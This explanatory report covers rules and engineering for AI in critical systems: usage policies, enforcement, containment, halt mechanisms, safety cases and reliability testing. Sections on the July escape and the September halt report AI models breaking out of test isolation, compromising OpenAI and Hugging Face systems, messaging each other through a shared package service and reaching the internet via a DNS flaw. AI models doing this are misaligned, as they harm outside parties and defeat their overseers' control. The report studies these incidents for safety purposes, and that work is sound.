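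Section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal year 2025, which Congress passed in December 2024, makes it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision. The section contains no penalty. The Senate committee's 2026 draft would have turned part of this policy into a prohibition by banning AI and autonomous systems from any decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon. Members of both parties had proposed a similar ban in 2023.

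The draft ban would not have covered the use of AI to choose nuclear targets. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed banning that in a separate bill, but the committee did not adopt it. A ban limited to the launch decision also would not prevent an AI from giving false warning of an attack. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that five American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a real attack would involve many more and reported the warning as a false alarm. He also had a separate radar network, which showed no missiles. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had misled the satellites. An AI that merged all the evidence into a single assessment could leave a later officer with less to question.

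In late 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications. The resolution urges nuclear-armed states to keep such systems under human control and oversight, and to publish policies committing them to do so. The United States and Russia voted against it, and General Assembly resolutions do not bind states.

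## What do AI developers require of their customers and themselves?

AI developers set conditions for their customers by contract, and some of these go further than the law. Anthropic requires customers who let its models control dangerous machinery to have both a person who can stop the machine and safety limits that the model cannot change. OpenAI forbids high-stakes automation without human review, including in critical infrastructure. A developer can cut off a customer who breaks these terms, but only while the model runs on servers the developer controls. Developers also have rules for their own training and internal use, and OpenAI tightened its rules after its models broke out of a test environment in July 2026. The companies wrote most of these rules themselves and can change them.

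### Four usage policies

A usage policy states what customers may do with a developer's models. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November, and Anthropic's *Usage Policy* on 12 November, according to the policy tracker ConductAtlas. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is almost two years older. Meta's policy for Llama 4 dates from April 2025. Llama 4 is an open-weight model, meaning users can download its weights (the parameters that determine its output) and run it on their own computers.

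| | Critical infrastructure | Weapons | Human review | Telling people affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High-stakes actions need human review | Bans development, procurement and use | Required for high-stakes actions in sensitive areas | No general duty, but bans deceit and impersonation |
| Anthropic | Bans disruption and break-ins | Bans design, production and targeting software | A qualified person must review high-risk recommendations | Customers must say that AI was used |
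| Google | Bans harm and disruption | No separate ban, but bans facilitating violence | "Human supervision" of decisions that harm people's rights | No general duty, but bans passing off AI content as human work in order to deceive |
| Meta (Llama 4) | Bans operating it | Bans military use and weapons development | No general requirement | Customers must disclose known dangers |

OpenAI's rule applies most directly to critical systems. It covers actions that materially affect a person's safety or access to essential services, and its list of sensitive areas includes critical infrastructure, medicine and the safety components of products. The rule would bar a water company from letting an OpenAI model change the chlorine dose without human review. But the policy doesn't define "human review". It doesn't specify how qualified the reviewer must be or whether the review must come before the action,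 so an engineer who skims a list of 200 completed valve changes every evening could claim to be reviewing them.

Google's requirement of "supervision" is looser still. Its examples, such as employment, housing and insurance, concern decisions about individuals, and a model that runs a pump is not clearly making such a decision. With an outright ban, Meta does not have to define adequate review, but the ban also rules out uses that a good fallback could make safe.

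### Anthropic's rules for machines

Anthropic has a separate set of conditions for what it calls "High-risk Physical Actions". They apply when equipment acts on a model's output without human approval and could injure someone. Examples are vehicles moving among people, presses and robot arms, pressure systems, devices that deliver drugs, fire suppression systems and industrial plant. The customer must meet three conditions:

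- A qualified person can observe the equipment and stop it at any time.
- The equipment stops or holds a safe state when that person intervenes, or when it loses its connection to Anthropic's service.
- The equipment itself, or a controller independent of the model's output, enforces any operating limits such as speed, pressure or dose.

Suppose a factory lets an AI model set the temperature of an industrial oven. If the model sets it to 400 degrees, a separate controller still cuts the heat at 250. A supervisor has a stop button, and the burner shuts off if the internet connection fails. This setup combines a human on the loop with a deterministic safeguard. It is more specific than the EU AI Act, which permits a fallback but doesn't expressly require one.

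The conditions still leave a good deal to the customer. The policy requires that somebody be able to observe each machine but does not limit how many one person can oversee, so one person could be responsible for fifty. It also does not require a safety integrity level or test results, though it states that existing laws on machinery, vehicles and medical devices still apply.

It is also unclear what the policy allows a utility to do with its own equipment. The main rule forbids customers to destroy, disrupt or break into critical infrastructure, and a water company running its own pumps would be doing none of these. But a shorter reminder after the list of physical actions describes the policy as prohibiting actions "related to" critical infrastructure. Read literally, that would rule out pump control altogether. A utility would be wise to get Anthropic's interpretation in writing before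 it starts design work.

The conditions don't apply to systems that only monitor equipment, or to plans and commands that a qualified person reviews before the equipment carries them out. They would therefore not apply to the fictional generator model in the December 2025 guidance, which predicts failures and leaves the repairs to people.

Anthropic requires a human in the loop when its models are used for advice or decisions about individuals. The reviewer must have the training to judge the output and the authority to change it, and the customer must tell the person affected that AI was involved. Anthropic relaxes the review requirement where a mistake is unlikely to hurt that person. For instance, an insurer may pay a claim in full without human review, but may not reject or reduce one without it. Anthropic's high-risk requirements used to cover only consumer-facing uses and exclude dealings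 between businesses, but they now apply to anyone who uses its models for such advice or decisions.

### Exceptions for governments

All three companies that sell access to their models reserve the right to make exceptions. Google may allow a prohibited use if substantial public benefits outweigh the harm. OpenAI may approve a specific partner for a specific use, sometimes with extra written terms. Anthropic may adapt its restrictions for some government customers if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate.

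Military contracts show how much the wording of such an exception matters. In a statement reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, OpenAI lists "no use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems" among its limits for the Pentagon. The contract language in the same statement is narrower, barring the AI from independently directing such weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Since Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each target, this clause may add little to the Pentagon's existing prohibitions. Like the directive, OpenAI's principles for national security work call vaguely for "appropriate human judgment". The Pentagon refused Anthropic's request for firmer limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

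### How a developer can enforce its terms

When a customer uses a model over the internet, every request passes through the developer's servers, so the developer can attach it to an account, run it through a classifier (a smaller model that labels dangerous content) and block the answer. Anthropic may respond to a suspected violation with a warning, slower service, suspension or termination. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* support page describes automated detection and human review. OpenAI also bans a violator's other accounts, tries to detect new ones and allows appeals.

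Some misuse is visible only across several accounts. An attacker might ask one account to find a flaw in a program and another to write code that exploits it, so that neither conversation looks alarming. At OpenAI, AI agents and staff search past activity for such patterns.

These methods detect forbidden content much better than they detect missing safeguards. If a company sends a model eight sensor readings and asks for a pump speed, the request looks the same whether an engineer checks the answer or it goes straight to the pump. The developer cannot see whether there is a stop button or an independent limit on pressure. The developer could ask for photographs, test reports or a site visit, but none of the three policies makes such proof a general condition of use. Compliance with the rules on human review therefore depends mostly on customers' honesty and their fear of the consequences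 if an accident reveals a breach.

Enforcement can cause a failure. If a developer suspends an account by mistake, the customer's equipment loses its AI without warning, as it would in a network fault. Anthropic's condition about lost connections covers this case, and any plant that depends on a hosted model needs the same fallback even if its supplier does not require one.

### Why the terms fail for downloadable models

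Once a model's weights are on someone else's computer, the developer doesn't receive the user's requests, so it can't monitor them or close the user's account. A user with modest skills can also retrain the model so that it stops refusing dangerous requests. If the developer later finds a serious fault, it can publish a corrected version but can't recall existing copies.

Meta's ban on operating critical infrastructure is still a term of its licence, so Meta could sue a company that broke it, but only if it found out. Some licences contain no such term. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 under the MIT licence, a standard software licence that does not restrict how people use the product.

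An infrastructure operator can run a downloadable model inside the plant without an internet connection, keep sensitive engineering data on site, and continue using the model if the supplier goes bankrupt or changes its terms. But the operator then has to provide every safeguard itself, because no supplier monitors how the model is used.

### Vetted users and delayed releases

A model that finds a flaw in a water company's control software can help the company repair it or help an attacker break in. If the developer blocks all requests to find such flaws, it also hampers defenders. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore vet some users and give them more access than the public gets.

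Anthropic has a Cyber Verification Program and a Life Sciences Verification Program, and it adjusts its safeguards for approved members. OpenAI's equivalents are Daybreak for cyber defence and Rosalind for life sciences. A utility's security team might apply to such a programme in order to test its own control software. Anthropic's policy already allows that work because the utility owns the system, but its automatic safeguards may block requests from a team that has not joined.

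Vetting reduces the number of people who can misuse a model, but an approved person may still misuse it, and anyone who steals an approved account gets the same access. Vetting programmes therefore complement monitoring but cannot replace it.

Developers also delay models or release them in stages. In 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, for nine months because it was worried about misuse. The reasons in 2026 were more concrete. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI rated its Astra model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. With suitable tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The rating required OpenAI to apply stronger safeguards.

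In August, OpenAI announced a two-week halt to part of the training of its newest models and put its largest planned training run on hold. It later held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model needed more time to meet the company's safety standards, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). OpenAI acknowledges that asking for stronger evidence slows its releases.

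OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI may help people repair flaws faster than attackers can find them. This is an argument for giving vetted defenders early access. The window's length depends partly on competitors, because it ends for everyone when somebody publishes the weights of an equally capable model.

### The July escape

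A model can do harm before any customer uses it. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems and had reduced some safeguards for the tests. The models got around the controls that isolated them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. They also compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had told them to target it.

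日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers used an internal service to fetch software packages. Agents that were supposed to be separate from each other wrote files to this service, using it as a message board, and also reached the internet through it. Safety engineers would call this a common-cause failure, because one shared component defeated both the barrier between the agents and the one between the agents and the internet.

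OpenAI's revised approach, described in *Managing frontier AI risk* (published on 18 November), divides a model's life into three stages. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage.

| Stage | Who uses the model | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal use | Employees, in their daily work | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
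| Public release | Customers | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation of misuse |

OpenAI does not yet trust alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend) to prevent harm during research on its own, so it relies on isolation. It trains its most capable models without live internet access, behind three barriers: a sandbox that restricts what the model can touch, a virtual machine that separates the job from the computer running it, and a boundary that cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. Teams of its strongest models repeatedly test these barriers by trying to escape, so that staff can find gaps before another model exploits them. If monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, the system alerts security staff and pauses the job automatically.

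The move to internal use is a large step because it gives the model access to the internet, staff messages, OpenAI's source code and parts of its infrastructure. Before that step, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to evade security restrictions and replays records of past programming work to see how the model behaves. It also tests how easy the model is to monitor. A model is easier to catch if, for example, it writes out its plan to cheat before cheating. Employees who use Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, normally must use a checker that sends risky actions back to them for a decision.

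### A halt within 35 seconds

On 20 September, an agent in training found a mistake in the set-up of DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, and sent questions to an outside chatbot. A monitor detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the job ran for about another two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it. The company then paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent layers of blocking.

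OpenAI launched a central halt system on 9 November, according to its *Safety* news page. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes how the system connects to every research job that runs a model and stops the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system acts on the servers that run the models, so it works even if a researcher forgot to write a stop function into a program.

The 35-second delay occurs because each server stores its last permission to produce output for a short time instead of checking continuously. When staff withdraw permission, the server stops once the stored copy expires. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero. If Control Room breaks down, output from the most capable research models also stops. A valve that a spring closes when the power fails works on the same principle.

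Although 35 seconds is quick for a research laboratory, it is slow for a machine. In the tank described earlier, where the level can rise 2 cm per second, the water could rise another 70 cm. Large groups of agents can also do a lot in that time. OpenAI has used 10,000 agents together on a single mathematical problem. If each took one action every ten seconds, they would take 35,000 actions before the halt took effect. Stopping the agents' output does not undo those actions or end a program that an agent has already started on another computer.

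Most of the September delay also came after the alarm, while people investigated and decided what to do. A faster switch doesn't shorten that period, so the automatic pause matters more for an escape to the internet. Control Room is most useful for problems that no automatic rule detects.

### Safety cases and other companies' commitments

Aviation and nuclear companies often have to present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes that companies make a similar case before continuing any major run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

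A simple safety case might claim that a model in training cannot reach the internet. The argument would list every route out, and the evidence would show that a tested barrier blocks each one. The case fails if the list misses a route. One that covered web traffic but overlooked DNS would have looked sound until 20 September. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody predicted.

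The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework provides for safety case reviews before public release when a model reaches certain dangerous capabilities. It extends these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which the company calls a "voluntary framework", sets out how it assesses catastrophic risks and decides whether to develop and release a model. In May 2025, under an earlier version, Anthropic introduced protections that included a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold a model's weights. Weights are very large files, so the limit makes them slow to steal. At 10 megabytes per second, for example, a thief would need almost 28 hours to copy one terabyte, which gives security staff time to notice. The limit works regardless of the skill of the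 thief, or of a model trying to copy itself.

Anthropic also holds a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation. An outside body issues the certificate after checking the company's procedures, but does not certify that a particular model is safe to connect to a power station.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for all AI. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, list OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which belongs to SpaceX. President Trump called the one-page document "morally binding". It asked for internal and outside checks but gave no dates. The companies agreed on dates in December, as reported by Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

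| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an auditor from outside the company |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for introducing technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt its own minimum standards for these controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent board members to check that it is complying |

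A company could meet the first three deadlines without making any model safer. It has to hire an auditor by the end of December, but there is no deadline for finishing the audit. Each company sets its own January standards, so two signatories could adopt very different ones and both comply. Outsiders would learn more from an audit if the auditor could choose what to test, see incident records and publish the results.

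The accord also doesn't cover Microsoft and Amazon, which sell AI services to many infrastructure operators, or the Chinese developers of open-weight models, because none of them signed it.

### Complaints about self-policing

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the accord's terms for companies as "police yourselves". Trump praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". His adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that safety and innovation do not conflict because safety earns trust. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, signed but called the accord only "a start".

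The objection to self-imposed rules is that a company can relax them when they become expensive. In April 2025, OpenAI said that it might adjust its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. The critic Gary Marcus told Fortune (2025) that nothing the company said about safety was "carved in stone". OpenAI's decisions to pause training and hold back a model in 2026 are evidence against the strongest version of this objection, since both caused delays. But Basu also cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An outside inspector with access to those warnings might have acted on them.

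Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks, told Axios that a temporary pause by one company is not enough and that governments should stop the creation of superhuman, autonomous systems (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). OpenAI does not accept that, but it asks governments to set safety and security requirements for developers and for companies that host or use models.

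Developers already face some outside enforcement. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. In May, OpenAI (2026) explained how its practices fit this law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Developers still write their own frameworks, so those that promise less have fewer commitments to violate. In November, California also sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which AI agents escaped their test environments, and asked the court to order safeguards.

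## How much testing would show that an AI is reliable enough?

It takes many trials to show that an AI rarely fails. If a system gets through about 30,000 trials without failing, a tester can claim with 95 percent confidence that it fails less than once in 10,000 trials. To show with the same confidence that it fails less than once in a billion hours, a single machine would have to run for more than 300,000 years without failing. These figures assume that real use resembles the tests and that nobody changes the system, but AI models change often. For the strictest targets, engineers have to combine testing with independent layers of protection and a reasoned argument that the whole arrangement is safe.

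### Counting failure-free trials

Suppose a system fails with probability p each time it has to act. It gets through one trial with probability 1 − p, and through n independent trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who wants confidence C chooses n so that a system this bad would have at most a 1 − C chance of passing. Solving for n gives:

n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(1 − p)

For p = 0.0001 and C = 95 percent, n is 29,956, or about 30,000. At 99 percent confidence, n is about 46,000. When p is small, n at 95 percent confidence is close to 3 ÷ p.

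The same shortcut works for systems that run continuously. The failure-free time needed is about 3 divided by the failure rate, so showing a rate of one failure in a billion hours requires three billion hours, or about 342,000 years.

A single failure during the test raises the number of trials needed to support the same claim of one in 10,000 to about 47,000 in total. Once the fault is fixed, it is more cautious to keep the failure in the calculation and assume that the fix changed nothing than to restart the count from zero. Littlewood and Wright showed this in 1997, as *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) explains. The fix may have missed the real cause or introduced a new fault.

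Engineers have also tried to save time by extrapolating from the rate at which they find bugs. The NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, applied this to an experimental program whose failure probability per input fell from 98 percent to less than 0.1 percent as programmers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would meet an aviation-style target after 23 fixes, but the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years of testing to appear.

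### Which safety integrity levels can testing reach?

Under IEC 61508, engineers state the probability that a protective function fails when needed if it has to act no more than about once a year. If it acts more often or continuously, they state failures per hour instead, as Britain's safety regulator HSE explains. The table lists the bands given by the equipment maker PR electronics and, for each band, how much failure-free testing is needed to show with 95 percent confidence that a function meets its weakest limit.

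| Level | Failures per demand | Demands needed | Failures per hour | Hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 30 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 (34 years) |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 300 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 3 million (340 years) |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 30 million (3,400 years) |
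| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million | 300 million (34,000 years) |

For functions that rarely act, testing can in principle demonstrate all four levels. Running 30,000 demands takes three weeks if a test rig can simulate each one in a minute, but almost three and a half years if each needs an hour of realistic plant behaviour.

Continuous functions are much harder to test. Testing a thousand copies side by side could demonstrate SIL 2 in about four months, but SIL 3 would take more than three years and SIL 4 about 34. Butler and Finelli considered a flight system allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour missions. Even with 10,000 copies on test, engineers could expect to wait 114 years for one failure.

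In *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) take a more cautious view than the one in the table. They see significant obstacles to relying on statistical testing alone for SIL 2 or higher, because the mathematics applies only under strict conditions. An AI that steers a car or adjusts a pump all day works continuously, so testing alone can realistically support SIL 1 and, with a very large fleet, perhaps SIL 2.

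### Trials have to resemble use

Testers should generate each test case with the same probability as it has in real operation, according to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022). Ladkin and Littlewood go further and insist that the mix of inputs in future use must be identical to the past mix. In their example, a particular combination of inputs switches the software into a hidden maintenance mode. The supplier's records leave that mode out because ordinary users never need it. If a new customer's equipment occasionally produces that combination, the software stops doing its job, even though all the other inputs match the old records.

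Test conditions matter too. In another of their cases, a developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly. Trials in a laboratory with good satellite reception would not have revealed the dependence, however many were run.

Testers also have to notice every failure. If an AI misreads a pressure gauge and testers don't compare its answer with the true pressure, they will record the error as a success. It is easy to check whether a valve closed, but much harder to check whether an agent's maintenance plan contains errors.

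The trials must also be independent. At a waterworks, 30,000 readings from one calm week are much weaker evidence than 30,000 spread over several years, because the calm readings are nearly copies of each other. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) studied a nuclear protection system and found that assuming independence can make reliability estimates "extremely optimistic". Software may pass a long test without failing and still be unacceptably likely to fail. The paper's method lets assessors include their doubts about independence in the calculation, which makes the claim weaker but easier to defend.

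### Updates and drift

Suppose a model that reads a camera image of a river gauge fails once in 100,000 readings in normal weather and once in 100 when there is frost on the lens. If only 0.1 percent of the test readings had frost, the overall failure probability in the test was:

0.999 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.00002

The model would probably pass a test with a limit of one failure in 10,000. In a cold month when a fifth of the readings have frost, the same model's failure probability rises to about 20 in 10,000, which is 20 times the limit and 100 times the rate in the test.

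Updating a model can make its test results out of date even if the conditions it works in stay the same. If a supplier releases a new version every two weeks and a full test takes three, each new version arrives before testers finish with the last one. Testers can rerun old cases quickly, but those cases are no longer a fair sample once developers tune each version to pass them. Even a change of settings creates a different system. An operator who lowers a language model's reasoning effort to save money needs new tests, because the old results came from a model that spent longer on each answer.

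A fixed trip largely avoids this problem. A rule that closes a valve at 4.75 m doesn't need retraining, so evidence about its software can accumulate for decades, although the valve and sensor still wear out.

### Waymo's 271 million miles

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, calculated that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that their death rate was no higher than that of US drivers. The US rate at the time was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

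A fleet that has fatal crashes must be tested over far more miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that cars with a death rate 20 percent below that of human drivers would have to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80 percent chance of showing that they are safer. A similar calculation gives between one and two billion miles for cars with half the human rate.

At the time, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. By the end of June 2026, their successors at Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. That is just short of RAND's figure of 275 million, but it does not settle the question about deaths. At the 2013 rate, human driving over that distance would result in about three deaths on average. A single death in the driverless fleet would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically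 significant result on deaths and does not report them as a separate category.

The evidence on injuries is much stronger, because injuries are more common. Waymo compared its cars with human drivers in the same areas and found 82 percent fewer crashes that injured anyone. It also found 95 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death (about three, where human drivers would have had about 58), and a difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

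Waymo chose the comparison and published the results, though it uses peer-reviewed methods and lets others download the data. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety covered about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that the study found 68 percent fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police than human drivers had, but a higher rate than human drivers in Austin. The two studies count different kinds of crash, so the smaller reduction does not contradict Waymo's figures. The Austin result suggests that the cars can perform worse in one city even when their average is good.

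Waymo's record also fits the formula's assumptions poorly. Waymo pools miles from many software releases because each release has too few on its own. A new release could be worse than the average of earlier ones, and the pooled total would take a long time to show it. The comparison excludes freeways, where Waymo's cars entered a construction closure in November 2026, and covers cities with little snow. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) add that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

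The miles therefore show that Waymo's cars have been in far fewer injury crashes than the human average on the city streets where they operate, but they don't establish that the next release will do as well or that the cars would be as safe in a Norwegian winter.

### Language models that must be right every time

Most AI benchmarks count how often a model answers correctly on one attempt, or at least once in several attempts. A model that controls equipment has to be right every time, including when someone words the same request differently. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them.

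The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. The researchers ran every question six times on 18 models. From the results they calculated the chance that a model would answer all four versions correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row. The five best models got 96 to 98 percent of individual answers right but passed this stricter test for only 86 percent of families on average. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4 percent.

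Small differences between models grow when every answer must be right. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single answers and 29.4 points behind when all 16 answers had to be right.

The top five models' mistakes cluster on particular questions, which the models get wrong repeatedly. As a result, they get 16 answers in a row right more often than the roughly 60 percent of the time expected if their mistakes were scattered at random. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on every run. Asking the model again or taking a vote among its answers will not correct those errors. Because mistakes cluster, testers also learn more by asking many different questions than by repeating the same one.

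Mistakes in visual perception, mainly misjudged positions and miscounted objects, made up 73 percent of the wrong answers. This is a reason for a plant to wire a gauge directly to the model instead of having the model read it through a camera. Reasoning effort mattered most for text and arithmetic. Reducing it from high to low cut Gemini 4 Carbon's consistency score on mathematical tasks from 97.5 to 55.1 percent.

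Kelly and colleagues chose questions that some model had already failed, so the test is harder for models than ordinary use. Its scores are therefore not failure rates for any real job. Individuals answered 90.8 percent of the original questions correctly, but each person tried a question only once, so this figure is not comparable with the models' score for 16 answers in a row.

If an error rate of 2 or 3 percent per answer applied to a safety function, it would fall in the SIL 1 band. SIL 3 would require an error rate at least 20 times lower. Demonstrating that takes about 3,000 independent trials without a failure, so a benchmark of 544 questions is too small.

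### Multiplying the layers

Engineers can reach a strict target without proving it for any one component if several safeguards must fail together before anyone gets hurt. Suppose an AI makes 10,000 decisions a year about filling a tank. Assume that:

- the AI gives a dangerous command once in 1,000 decisions;
- the operator who checks its commands misses one dangerous command in 10;
- the trip that should close the valve fails once in 1,000 demands.

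If these failures are independent, the probability of an accident per decision is:

0.001 × 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0000001

That is one in 10 million, or one accident in 1,000 years. Showing this directly would take 30 million failure-free decisions. Testing the AI and the trip separately would take only about 3,000 failure-free trials each, and a few hundred exercises would give a fair estimate for the operator.

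Now suppose the AI, the operator's screen and the trip all use the same level sensor, and that 1 percent of the AI's dangerous commands happen because this sensor reads too low. In those cases the operator sees nothing wrong and the trip does not fire. The probability becomes:

(0.99 × 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.001) + (0.01 × 0.001) ≈ 0.00001

The plant would now have an accident about every 10 years on average, a hundred times more often than before. Almost all the risk comes from the shared sensor, so making the trip ten times more reliable would make no noticeable difference. Giving the trip its own float switch would bring the expected interval between accidents back to about 900 years, if the switch and its trip fail once in 1,000 demands independently of the sensor.

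Testing the layers together does not easily reveal such a link. Butler and Finelli imagine programs that each fail once in 10,000 hours and fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would most likely show no joint failure. An engineer who took this as proof that the programs fail independently would claim about three joint failures in 100 million hours, a rate hundreds of times lower than the true one.

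In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, programmers wrote 27 versions of the same program from one specification. Across a million test inputs, several versions failed on the same input far more often than would be expected by chance. AI models behave similarly. In one family of spatial questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, 15 of the 18 models, which came from three competing companies, failed the same variant. Multiplying the error rates of a model and its checker would therefore greatly underestimate how often both fail.

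Under IEC 61508, a designer may not claim that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less than once in 100,000 hours unless the system meets the standard. An AI controller that has worked flawlessly for years would therefore earn only limited credit, and the separate safety function has to provide the rest. No comparable rule supports the operator's figure of one miss in 10, and the operator may miss more often when the AI's mistake looks plausible.

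### What officials accept as proof

Official rules seldom specify how many trials are enough. The staged-testing advice for plants, the Pentagon's weapons directive and the EU's AI Act don't set a number. The FDA comes closer, because a device maker can commit to a pass mark in advance. But a pass mark also needs a sample size, because a model that finds 90 of 100 collapsed lungs in a test may have a true detection rate of only about 83 percent.

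Even IEC 61508, which sets numerical targets, does not require a company to show by measurement that its software meets them. Instead, it recommends development methods for each level. Ladkin and Littlewood call this an apparent oddity, since the software is part of a function that has a numerical target. They know of very few cases where a company has shown assessors that its software meets the target.

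Ashmore (2014), of Britain's defence science laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can measure software reliability in some cases but probably not in all, so standards are unlikely to demand it. He warns that a company that does only what the standard requires may miss chances to reduce risk where measurement is possible. A simple trip is a good candidate for measurement because engineers can test it thousands of times on a rig, but a pilot's AI assistant is a poor one because it meets a new situation on every flight.

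Testing also needs independent testers. The Pentagon proposed cutting its operational test office's funding by two-thirds, while the Senate committee's draft defence bill would have given the office more work. According to Liang, the bill would have required the office to ensure that autonomous weapons work "as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries".

The formula gives a rough idea of how much such a cut could weaken a reliability claim. After 3,000 failure-free trials, testers can claim a failure probability below 0.1 percent. With 1,000, they could claim only that it is below 0.3 percent. Weapons get far fewer live tests than that, and 30 successful firings would show only that a weapon fails less than one time in 10. The office could make up some of the difference with simulation, but it would then need staff who can check whether the simulation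 is realistic.

### Building a safety case

Where testing cannot reach the target, a safety case can combine it with other evidence. For the tank, the main claim might be that it overflows less than once in 500 years. The argument would divide this into smaller claims, each with its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The AI sends no more than 10 dangerous commands a year | Logs from a trial period, checked against an independent level gauge |
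| The AI cannot change the trip's limit | Wiring diagrams and attempts by specialists to break in |
| The trip closes the valve when needed | 3,000 simulated demands and regular tests of the real valve |
| No single fault disables both the AI and the trip | An analysis of shared power, sensors and maintenance |

A safety case can support a stronger claim than testing alone because it can include evidence that a component has no dangerous faults at all. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) gives the basic formula, in which the probability of failure is the chance that the software is faulty multiplied by the chance that faulty software fails. Suppose engineers thoroughly analyse the trip's short program and conclude that it has only a 1 percent chance of containing a dangerous fault. If tests show that a faulty version would fail at most once in 1,000 demands, the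 overall probability of failure is at most 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000. Testing alone would need 300,000 demands to show that.

The 1 percent is partly a matter of judgement. This reasoning also helps little with a neural network, because assessors can be almost certain that a large model gives a wrong answer to some input. The chance of a fault is then close to 100 percent, and only the measured failure rate counts. The strongest safety cases for AI will therefore rest mainly on the simple parts around it.

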